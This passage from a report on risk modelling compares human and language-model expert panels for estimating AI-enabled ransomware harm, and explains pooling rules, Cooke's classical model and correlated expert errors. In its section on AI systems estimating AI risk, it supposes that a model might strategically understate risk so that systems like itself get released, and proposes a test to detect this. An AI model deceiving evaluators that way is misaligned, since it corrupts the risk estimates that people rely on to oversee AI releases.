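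Gaps of this size multiply. Suppose the simulated experts give half the human figure for the number of criminal groups, for the attempts per group and for the loss per success, and are 6 percent lower on each of the three step probabilities. Their total is then about a tenth of the human one:

0.5³ × 0.94³ = 0.10

A human estimate of $40.5 million a year would become $4.2 million. In SaferAI's comparison, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could likewise be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues conclude that their totals from simulated experts may all be too low.

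The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, and they sometimes estimated a lower risk for a system that could solve harder tasks. These lower estimates look like errors, since the prompt stated that the system could also solve all the easier tasks. But SaferAI may have ranked the tasks incorrectly, or a task's relevance to the attack may have influenced the estimates more than its difficulty.

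Lorenz and Fritz's results show why raising every simulated estimate to correct for the low quantities would be a mistake. The table gives the median final answers to two of the same ransomware questions, for an AI system that can solve the hardest test task. The last row is the product of the two medians.

| | Baseline supplied | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
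| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two models had the same evidence and personas, yet one model's total is 19 times the other's. Their written reasons don't explain the gap, because both include police pressure and a saturated criminal market as limits on growth and differ only in how much growth happens before those limits apply. The direction of the error therefore depends on the model, and an adjustment that improved the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 would make those from Claude Opus 4.1 worse.

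The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of persona. On the ransomware questions, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, and the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After the feedback round, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore far from independent, and their agreement is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from the disagreement between models.

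Comparisons with people are also hard to interpret when the people disagree. In SaferAI's malware pilot, the two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of the group that gave the higher estimates, while an earlier SaferAI estimator had matched the more cautious experts. A developer and a critic could therefore cite different simulated panels and each claim agreement with human experts.

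For the pilot's third task, the models put the criminals' chance of success at 51 to 61 percent, well above the estimates from both human groups. This is possibly because they treated the task's long solve time as a sign of difficulty, when the task was more tedious than difficult.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) also found low estimates in ordinary security work, where language models rating companies' security controls generally assigned lower risk than human experts did. The gap was widest for issues such as incomplete equipment inventories and smaller for threats from outside suppliers.

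### A gap that came from the question

One disagreement between the human and simulated experts in the ransomware study arose because they started from different figures. The experts' worksheet stated that 30 percent of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average, then asked for the mean ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five simulated experts on each model started from $165,000, which is 30 percent of that.

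The simulated experts' reading fits the literal wording, but it is wrong for the risk model, which already includes the chance of payment as a separate step. The same mistake in the extortion model would average the loss over all 20 attacks that reach the last step, including the eight that fail there. This would lower the estimated loss per success from $1.5 million to $0.9 million, and the yearly total from $18 million to $10.8 million.

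Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer. They stated the condition explicitly and ran the question again. Every simulated expert's estimate for the weakest AI system was then within 6 percent of $550,000. Making the same correction with a human panel would have required bringing back nine specialists.

The feedback round made the mistake worse. One persona on Claude Opus 4.1 started from the correct figure and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that most of the panel's answers were far lower, it lowered its own to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. The corresponding persona on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had understood the question differently. The mediator only summarized the answers. Human experts also move toward the group, but a facilitator who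 asked why their answers differed might have caught the ambiguity.

### Predicting scores that are already known

Because nobody can observe the true values in a risk model, Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated experts on numbers they could check. They hid one AI system's success rate on a hacking test, gave the simulated experts the results and descriptions of the other systems, and asked them to estimate the missing rate. They did this for Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. In CyberGym, a system must write working demonstrations of 1,507 software flaws.

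Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other systems' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Two of the three models with downloadable weights did about as well as the leading ones. The third, Llama-4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on Cybench.

Part of the simulated experts' success on BountyBench came from the easy distinction between repairing flaws and detecting them. AI systems succeed at repair far more often, so an estimate based only on the kind of task achieves a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the simulated experts' correlation was 0.71.

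The language models' ranges were less reliable than their central estimates. The stated range contained the true score in 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the test. Treating these as 80 percent ranges would therefore usually overstate the panel's certainty. Ranges that are too narrow can also lower the fitted mean, as they did in two of SaferAI's scenarios.

Predicting a test score is much easier than predicting harm. One simulated expert estimated GPT-4o's Cybench score at about 30 percent by placing it between a system that scored 22.5 percent and one that scored 38 percent. To estimate an attacker's chance of gaining access in the same way, an expert would need the real success rates of attackers using 20 other AI systems, and nobody has that data.

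Risk models also require estimates for systems more capable than any yet observed. On CyberGym, the panel's largest error came when the hidden system had outperformed all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate. The same weakness appeared when Lorenz and Fritz used two language models to repeat a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human experts' figure of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

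Rerunning the sea-level panel with measurements made after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11 to 28 percent. This shows that a simulated panel responds to new evidence, but not that it responds by the right amount. The new measurements covered only a few years and differed from the earlier trend by fractions of a millimeter, which seems a weak reason to cut a forecast for 2300 from 1,178 to 941 millimeters.

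### Filling probability tables and supplying priors

A language model can also fill in a whole conditional probability table. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) did this for 80 published networks on subjects from medicine to finance. They gave each model a network's diagram and a description of its nodes, then compared the model's tables with the published ones.

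Asking about each state of a node separately, then rescaling the answers to add up to 1, generally worked better than asking for the whole row at once. GPT-4o performed best overall, and most models did better than a table that makes every state equally likely, which is a low standard because making such a table takes no expertise. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than the others. The models failed to beat the simple baselines on a network about industrial dust explosions, which had nodes with four or five states.

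The tables were more useful as a prior, a starting estimate to combine with data. Nafar and colleagues treat the model's probability as if it came from a chosen number of past observations:

combined probability = (weight × model's probability + observed successes) / (weight + observed attempts)

Suppose a language model estimates the chance of access at 0.30, the analyst gives that estimate the weight of 10 observations, and one of 10 recorded attempts succeeds. The combined probability is (3 + 1) / 20 = 0.20. Starting from an uninformed 0.50 with the same weight would give 0.30. Across the 80 networks, GPT-4o's tables combined with three samples of data came closer to the published tables than tables estimated from 30 samples alone. With 10,000 samples, the tables estimated from data alone were best.

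AutoElicit tested priors from language models on data that no model could have seen in training. Capstick and colleagues wanted to predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. Confirming each case requires a health professional to analyze a sample. They asked language models how strongly each measurement should affect the prediction, and used the answers as priors. The predictor with these priors reached its best accuracy after about 15 confirmed results, more than six months sooner than one with uninformative priors.

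They also found that language models given data in a prompt do not reliably update on it by the rules of probability. It is therefore safer to take only the prior from the model and calculate the update with a formula.

These results come from fields with a large literature. Jackson and colleagues report that Selby and colleagues, in *Had enough of experts?* (2024), also obtained informative priors, but found that they differed between models and favored subjects well covered in the training data. Attacks that use new AI systems are not well covered in that data.

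Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, used language models to help choose the arrows in a network about sleep and health. They report that this network had lower entropy, a measure of uncertainty, than those built by human experts or statistical methods, and present this as a sign of greater precision. But a network with the wrong arrows can also have low entropy, so the result doesn't show that the network is accurate.

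### How well newer models forecast

Forecasts of public events can be checked against what happened. The models studied so far are mostly from 2024 and 2025. *Foresight Arena* (2026) quotes early results from ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of forecasting questions. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), the public 0.121, and the best models of the time 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test of leading models on 300 questions from the betting market Kalshi. The models were overconfident and mostly did worse than if they had given the base rate.

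*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026) gave more recent models a stricter test. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web and forecast all 104 matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Many people with money at stake set the market's odds, so a model can forecast well and still fail to beat them.

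All four models favored the same result in 92 percent of matches. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since most matches have an obvious favorite and the models could look up the odds. One model cited the market in every forecast and another in only 12 percent of them.

Forecasters also have much more evidence about football than about AI risk. Each team has a long record, the odds are public and the result arrives within weeks. Forecasting matches well shows that a model can weigh such evidence, which is some reason to trust its estimate of a baseline built from incident records, but a much weaker reason to trust its estimate of how many new criminals a future AI system would attract.

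### Objections and replies

A fair criticism of simulated experts is that their estimates of AI risk have never been checked against real outcomes. Lorenz and Fritz reply that human panels' estimates haven't been either, and that an estimator can still fail tests that any reliable one must pass. For example, its answers should get worse when the analyst withholds relevant facts. When the names of the systems and the test were withheld, the correlation between estimated and true scores on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Such tests can rule out some bad estimators, but passing them doesn't show that 0.30 is the right chance of access. Jackson and colleagues still list calibration against real outcomes as an unsolved problem.

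#### Answers in the training data

A language model may have seen the answers in its training data. Nafar and colleagues could not exclude this, because their 80 networks are public. Memorized scores explain little of Lorenz and Fritz's result. When they asked the models for Cybench scores from memory, without showing them the other systems' results, the average errors were about three to four times as large as in the main test. On systems whose scores appeared after the models' training data ended, the errors rose only slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points.

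The problem will grow for comparisons with human panels. SaferAI's human estimates have been public since December 2025, so a newer model could reproduce them from memory and seem to confirm them. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites a 2026 finding that models prompted to forget later events behave differently from models that never learned of them. New comparisons need human answers that researchers keep private until the test is over.

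#### AI systems estimating the risk from AI

Jackson and colleagues worry about circularity, because the estimator and the system being assessed are the same kind of technology. If language models in general underestimate how much such systems can help criminals, the evidence and the estimate may share the error, and adding more language models to the panel would not reveal it.

An analyst can, however, use an older model or one from another developer as the estimator, and supply it with test results that people have measured. This avoids the most direct circularity, in which a system assesses itself, but an older model also has less knowledge. GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff was September 2024, so its estimates about the AI systems of 2025 had to rely on the information in the packet.

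A more capable model might also answer strategically, for example by giving low estimates so that developers release systems like itself. Jackson and colleagues say this concern grows as models become more capable and more aware that they are being evaluated. An analyst could ask the same question several times, changing only the name of the developer whose system is being assessed. If the model estimates the chance of access at 0.40 for a rival's system and 0.30 for an identical system from its own developer, something other than the evidence is affecting its answer. A model that lowered its estimates for every AI system would pass this check, so people also have to answer some of the questions.

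The analyst running a panel of language models may have a motive to report low risk. At $11 a run, a developer could try dozens of personas, wordings and models and publish the panel with the lowest risk estimate. Human panels are too slow and expensive to rerun this way. A regulator could require developers to register the prompts and models in advance and to report every run.

#### Whether anyone should accept the numbers

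Policymakers may trust a human panel more than an equally accurate simulated one, because human experts have reputations to lose and can answer questions in a hearing. Defenders of simulated panels point out that these panels leave a complete record of every prompt, answer and revision, which few human studies can match.

But the stated reasons in that record can be incomplete. When Claude Opus 4.1 started from the wrong ransom figure, that figure appeared in its reasoning traces but never in its written explanations. Lorenz and Fritz also sorted 1,862 explanations from people and models by the kinds of reasoning they contained. Once they accounted for the panel and the question, the kinds of reasoning explained only about 2 percent more of the variation in the estimates. Sensible reasons are therefore weak evidence that an estimate is sensible.

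### Dividing the work between people and models

Jackson and colleagues favor combining automated estimates with human oversight, and the comparisons suggest a way to do this. In the ransomware model, four of the ten factors are quantities: the number of groups, the attempts per group, the ransom and the cost of recovery. If human experts answered only those, each would give 20 estimates instead of 50. Simulated experts could supply the probabilities, since their estimates of these were close to the human panel's. People should still answer a random sample of the probability questions, because the two panels were close in one scenario and might not be in another.

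SaferAI had one cybersecurity specialist check all the simulated estimates for implausible values, which is cheaper than using a panel. The reviewer should give a few estimates of their own before seeing the language model's, as when reviewing a table filled in by a formula.

Simulated experts are also useful for testing a questionnaire before human experts answer it. An analyst can run the draft through two or three models and look for questions where the answers fall into separate clusters, as they did at $165,000 and $550,000. Each cluster may reflect a different reading of the question, in which case the analyst can clarify the wording.

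## Weighting experts equally or by performance

A panel usually gives several answers for each node, but the model takes only one. Suppose one expert puts the chance of access at 1 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. In the extortion model, the first answer gives an expected loss of $0.9 million a year and the second gives $18 million. The analyst needs a rule for combining them and has to decide whether to weight both experts equally.

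### Rules for combining answers

The linear pool is a weighted average:

P = w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + …

A linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' answers, with weights that add up to 1. If two experts answer 1 percent and 20 percent, equal weights give a pool of 10.5 percent. This figure suits a calculation of expected loss, because it is the right probability for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct. But high answers dominate the pool. If the first expert's answer fell from 1 percent to 1 in a million, the pool would fall only to 10 percent.

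The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities, then rescales so that the chances of success and failure add up to 1. For two equally weighted experts:

P = √(p1 × p2) / [√(p1 × p2) + √((1 − p1) × (1 − p2))]

This gives 4.8 percent. Low answers count for much more in the logarithmic pool. The same change to 1 in a million would cut the result to 0.05 percent, and a single answer of zero would make it zero regardless of the other answers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, mention one advantage of this pool, that the result is the same whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. If a test result doubles the odds of access, the logarithmic pool becomes 9.1 percent in either order. The linear pool becomes 17.7 percent if each expert updates first and 19.0 percent if the analyst pools first.

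The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are. With two experts it equals the average, but a third expert who says 2 percent lowers it to 2 percent if that answer falls between the other two. This reduces the effect of a careless extreme answer, but also that of an expert who has noticed something the others missed.

Some analysts make the average more extreme by raising its odds to a power above 1. They reason that experts with different evidence would be more confident if they combined it, so a plain average is too cautious. A power of 1.5 lowers the odds from 0.117 to 0.040 and the probability from 10.5 to 3.9 percent.

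| Rule | Answers of 1% and 20% | Yearly loss | Answers of 1%, 2% and 20% | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10.5% | $9.5 million | 7.7% | $6.9 million |
| Median | 10.5% | $9.5 million | 2.0% | $1.8 million |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.8% | $4.3 million | 3.6% | $3.2 million |
| Linear pool made more extreme | 3.9% | $3.5 million | 2.3% | $2.1 million |

Making the average more extreme can produce badly wrong estimates in a risk model, because the formula moves every answer away from 50 percent rather than away from the baseline. Suppose two experts start from a baseline probability of 0.20 for access, and each has separate evidence that AI raises it to 0.30. If the evidence is independent, together it supports a probability of about 0.42, but the formula lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.22.

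#### Averaging ranges

Experts also give ranges, which an analyst can combine in two ways. Suppose the first expert is 90 percent sure that the chance of access is between 0.5 and 2 percent, and the second that it is between 16 and 24 percent. Averaging the ends of the ranges, which statisticians call averaging quantiles, gives 8 to 13 percent, a range that neither expert thinks is likely to contain the truth. Averaging the two distributions instead gives a range of about 0.6 to 24 percent, with most of the probability near the experts' answers. Both methods give the same mean, so the expected loss from this node is the same, but the first conceals the disagreement.

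Colson and Cooke report a test of averaged quantiles on 33 expert studies. In 18, the true answers fell outside the averaged ranges so often that a statistician would reject the ranges at the usual 5 percent level.

Ranges are useful even to an analyst who wants only a best guess. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average of medians without limit. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that very large misses are common enough in expert forecasts that adding more experts may not stabilize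 the average. The same problem could affect nodes such as the number of criminal groups.

### Cooke's classical model

All these rules can give some experts more weight than others. The best-known way to set the weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. It scores experts on seed questions, which are questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For every seed question and every real one, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the answer.

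These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. Over ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true answers in them. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the gap between these proportions and the actual ones like this:

statistic = 2N × [s1 ln(s1/0.05) + s2 ln(s2/0.45) + s3 ln(s3/0.45) + s4 ln(s4/0.05)]

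N is the number of seed questions, and s1 to s4 are the shares of true answers that fall in each of the four intervals. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large. The analyst computes it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| | Below 5% value | 5% value to median | Median to 95% value | Above 95% value | Statistic | Calibration score |
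|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For Expert A, the calculation is 20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)] = 0.89. Expert B's ranges missed six of the ten answers when they should have missed about one. Ranges can also be too wide. An expert whose ranges contained all ten answers, five on each side of the median, would score 0.55, because 90 percent ranges should miss occasionally.

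#### Information, cutoff and weights

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges so wide that nobody could use them. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones. The analyst takes a range that covers all the experts' answers and the true one, adds 10 percent at each end, and calculates what share of it, r1 to r4, each of the expert's intervals takes up:

information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r1) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r4)

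Suppose this background range runs from 0 to 100. Expert A answers 10, 30 and 60, which scores 0.41, and Expert B answers 20, 25 and 35, which scores 1.47. Each expert's full score is their average over all the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. If these information scores are typical of the two experts, the products are 0.34 for A and 0.0026 for B, so A gets more than 99 percent of the weight. Calibration scores differ between experts by factors of hundreds or thousands, but information scores differ only by a factor of about three, so a badly calibrated expert can't gain much weight by giving narrow ranges.

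Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The scoring rule needs this cutoff so that experts score best over many questions by stating what they believe. The theory doesn't specify the cutoff, so the software tries different values and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the highest product of calibration and information. The chosen cutoff often excludes good experts as well as bad ones, because combining their estimates with the best expert's would only widen the distribution. In 15 of the 33 studies, a single expert received all the weight.

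The choice of weights can determine the result. If Expert A gave the 20 percent estimate for access, the performance-weighted answer is 19.9 percent, or $17.9 million a year. If A gave the 1 percent estimate, it is 1.1 percent, or $1.0 million. Equal weights give $9.5 million in both cases.

Expert B's poor score is hard to explain by luck, but smaller gaps between experts' scores could easily be luck. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. If two such experts answer different seed questions, one will score at least four times as high as the other about a quarter of the time, even though neither is better.

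#### An example with nine experts

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of the harm that species carried by ships have done to the US Great Lakes. Like SaferAI's ransomware panel, it had nine experts. They answered 13 seed questions about figures that government reports later published, such as the weight of fish caught commercially in 2006. The 41 real questions included what those figures would have been if ocean-going ships had never entered the lakes.

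The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about two in a billion. Performance weighting gave weight to only two experts, 65 percent to one and 35 percent to the other. Equal and performance weights gave similar medians for the harm, but the equally weighted ranges were on average 34 percent wider.

The design closely resembles a study of AI uplift, which also compares the actual world with one that nobody can observe. It has the same weakness, because the seed questions tested how well the experts knew the lakes as they were, and nobody can score their estimates for the lakes without the invaders.

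### Whether performance weights do better

In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens published a database of 45 studies, with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions each. Performance weights beat equal weights, but the comparison used the same seed questions that had set the weights. A proper test would use the real questions, but their answers later became known in only two studies. Researchers instead set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

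Clemen (2008) raised this problem in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five.

In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) objected that removing a question favors the experts who did badly on it. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. If they are weighted by how well their probabilities fit the tosses, they get equal weight, and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, which lowers the pooled probability of the missing tail to 0.32. Removing any toss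 lowers the pooled probability of its outcome in the same way, so the test makes the weights look worse than they are.

The table counts how often the performance-weighted pool had the higher product of calibration and information on questions that had not set the weights.

| Test | Studies | How the questions were divided | Performance weights better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | All but one predict the last | 9 of 14 |
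| Cooke, in reply | 13 | Each half predicts the other | 20 of 26 |
| Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) | 62 | Every possible split | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 80% predict 20% | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 80% predict 20% | 42 of 49 |

The five results are not independent, because the 49 studies include the 33 and the first three tests draw largely on the 2008 database. Cooke also slightly overstates his case in his reply. He gives 0.12 percent as the probability of 20 or more wins in 26 if the weights made no difference, but that is the probability of 21 or more. The probability of 20 or more is 0.47 percent, assuming that two halves of one study are independent. Lin and Cheng did two further analyses that also removed one question at a time. The one covering 28 studies found a significant advantage for performance weights, and the one covering 40 did not. Even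 so, the larger and more recent collections clearly favor performance weights.

The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, their average calibration score on held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but their higher information scores made up for this. Whether narrower ranges are worth the lower calibration depends on the decision. A regulator who worries about the upper end of a range may prefer one that is too wide to one that is too narrow.

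For best guesses, the choice between equal and performance weights matters less than the choice to pool the experts' whole distributions rather than average their medians. Across about 570 predictions in the same studies, averaging the medians typically gave an error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool. The equally weighted pool's error was therefore about 13 percent larger than the performance-weighted pool's.

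Results also varied widely between panels, with the performance-weighted score ranging from less than half to more than seven times the equally weighted score across the 33 studies. The weights helped most when the panel's best expert was very well calibrated. Economists who combine forecasts have often found that a simple average does as well as estimated weights, because errors in estimating the weights cancel the gain. The same could easily happen here, since the weights are estimated from only about ten seed questions per study.

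#### Skill or luck

Performance weights make sense only if some experts really are better at this than others. To test whether they are, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled each panel's answers to each seed question among imaginary experts, repeating this 1,000 times per panel. If differences between experts were only luck, about 2.5 of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5 percent of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

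This is good evidence that calibration is a lasting trait within one set of similar questions. It doesn't show that the trait carries over to other kinds of questions, because the shuffled answers were all to seed questions.

Most experts are also poorly calibrated. In the 33 studies, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05 on calibration. At that rate, a panel of nine, as in SaferAI's study, might contain two or three experts who score above 0.05.

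### Seed questions for AI risk

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank seed questions about the same subject as the real questions above those about a neighboring subject. They also rank questions about the future above questions about the past, because an expert may have seen the answers to questions about the past. General knowledge questions don't work, because experts do no better on them than other people and their scores don't predict how well they answer questions in their field.

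For the extortion model, an analyst might consider these:

| Seed question | Node it resembles | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| In what share of a security firm's test attacks next quarter will its testers get in? | Access without AI | In three months |
| What share of one negotiator's clients paid a ransom last year? | Extortion | Now, in private files |
| What will the next leading AI model score on an unpublished hacking test? | AI capability | In weeks or months |
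| How many of 50 novices will complete a practice task with AI, and how many without? | Uplift | When the trial ends |

The last question is the closest to what the experts have to estimate. Trials like this are rare, but each can supply several seed questions if the researchers share the results with an analyst before publication. The 2025 laboratory trial, for instance, could have supplied one for each of its five tasks. But no trial supplies a seed question about how many people would commit a crime if it became easier.

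#### Whether skill carries over

Seed questions about benchmark scores are the easiest to write, but they are probably the least informative about how well experts estimate harm. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect that someone good at one kind of estimation task will be good at another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other, which is the kind of judgment an uplift estimate requires.

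In *Scalable Delphi*, the language models GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted benchmark scores about equally well but disagreed widely about the number of ransomware attempts. Their benchmark predictions would therefore have given an analyst almost no reason to prefer one model's ransomware estimate to the other's. Human experts might behave differently, but nobody seems to have tested whether people who predict benchmarks or incidents well also estimate harm well.

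Seed questions about incidents are closer to harm, but they mostly test knowledge of the baseline, so an analyst could weight experts separately for baseline nodes and uplift nodes. Each field also needs its own seed questions, so a model covering criminal groups, network attacks and losses might need 30 in total.

No realistic set of seed questions can test estimates of very rare events. An analyst would need several hundred resolved cases to tell whether an expert should have said 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

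#### How quickly the questions age

A seed question stops working once the experts can look up the answer. Benchmark scores appear online within days of a model's release, and SaferAI's experts answered in their own time over several weeks. The analyst would have to use unpublished tests or collect the seed answers in a supervised session.

The results also become less relevant as AI systems change. An expert who judged the AI systems of 2024 well might have understood why those systems failed at long tasks, but that understanding is little help in judging systems that no longer fail at them. Questions about ransom payments or recovery costs should stay relevant longer, because those change more slowly.

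The calibration score treats seed questions as independent, but when progress is fast, one surprise can determine the answers to many benchmark questions. Suppose an expert expects slow progress and a better training method then raises every score. If 0, 1, 4 and 5 of the ten true answers fall in the expert's four intervals, from lowest to highest, the calibration score is about 0.0003 and the expert loses almost all weight for one mistake. The weight goes to experts who expected fast progress but may have no special insight into crime. Seed questions about different years and different kinds of evidence reduce this problem.

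### Why AI risk models mostly use equal weights

Most AI risk estimates published so far weight experts equally. Murray and colleagues mix the results of their nine experts, and *Scalable Delphi* takes the mean of its simulated experts' answers, or the median when the answers are skewed. The Forecasting Research Institute and Righetti report medians.

The shortage of good seed questions is probably the main reason. Another is the extra work. SaferAI's experts already gave 50 estimates each, and ten seed questions would increase that by a fifth. SaferAI also asks for a range and a confidence level, while the classical model uses three fixed percentiles. An analyst would have to change the questions or convert the answers, and converting them requires an assumption about whether a best guess is a median. Cooke and colleagues add that few analysts know the method well enough to explain it to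 the people who commission a study.

Performance weights would also be hard to defend in a field as divided as AI risk. If the analyst gave all the weight to one or two of nine experts, critics could object that the choice of seed questions had determined which experts received it. The analyst could partly address this objection by publishing the questions and the scoring rule before anyone responds.

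Reputation is a poor substitute for seed questions for weighting experts. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review cites a study of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not performance. Weights based on citations also did badly.

Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default for uplift and harm, while performance weights are worth trying on baseline nodes with good incident records. Colson and Cooke suggest testing performance weights on held-out seed questions and using equal weights if the performance weights do no better. The seed answers are still useful in that case. If the panel's 90 percent ranges contained the truth only half the time, its ranges for the real questions are probably too narrow, and the analyst can show the experts their seed results before they give their final estimates.

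## Allowing for experts who share the same errors

Weighting experts differently cannot remove an error they all make. SaferAI's nine specialists worked in the same field and presumably read much of the same research. They also received the same risk model and baseline figures, and discussed their answers before giving final ones. If a baseline figure was too low, all nine estimates were probably too low. Experts who never meet can also start from the same figures. For example, the background material for the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of them were 5 percent.

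### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Suppose each expert's error has a variance (average squared size) of σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together. Each error then has a part that all the experts share, with variance ρσ², and a part of the expert's own. Averaging n estimates shrinks only the second part:

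variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine experts whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent experts. As a panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no panel can be equivalent to more than two independent experts.

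| Correlation | 3 experts | 9 experts | 30 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, call such upper limits "remarkably low." They build on a model from *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) that combines the experts' whole distributions and allows for dependence between them. Both papers focus on normally distributed errors. The short formula doesn't require normality, but it assumes that the experts are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the errors average zero in the long run.

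Winkler found the combined distribution quite sensitive to how strongly the experts' errors are correlated. Suppose one expert is typically off by 0.10 and puts the chance of access at 0.30, while a second is typically off by 0.05 and says 0.24. If their errors are unrelated, the model gives 0.25. If the correlation is 0.8, it gives 0.22, which is lower than both answers because the less accurate expert's answer is probably too high, and the other expert's probably is too.

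An analyst would need very good evidence about the correlation to defend that result. Ten seed questions are far too few to provide it. Two experts whose errors have a true correlation of 0.5 could easily show anything from −0.2 to 0.9 on ten questions, and a panel of nine has 36 pairs to estimate. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* recommends assuming one common correlation for the whole panel, which did better than other methods on economic and experimental forecasts with little past data.

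### What agreement between experts can hide

Experts who share an error agree with one another, so the spread of their answers doesn't reveal it. Suppose nine estimates of access average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the experts' errors are independent, the average is typically off by 0.017, or $1.5 million a year in the extortion model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same spread implies a typical error of 0.053, or $4.7 million, and at a correlation of 0.8 the typical error is 0.10, or $9 million.

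Averaging the experts' whole distributions, as SaferAI does, avoids the worst of this problem. If nine experts give identical distributions, their average is that same distribution, so the analyst gains no false confidence from the number of experts. An analyst would gain false confidence by dividing the spread by the square root of nine, or by treating each answer as independent evidence.

### Correlations in real panels

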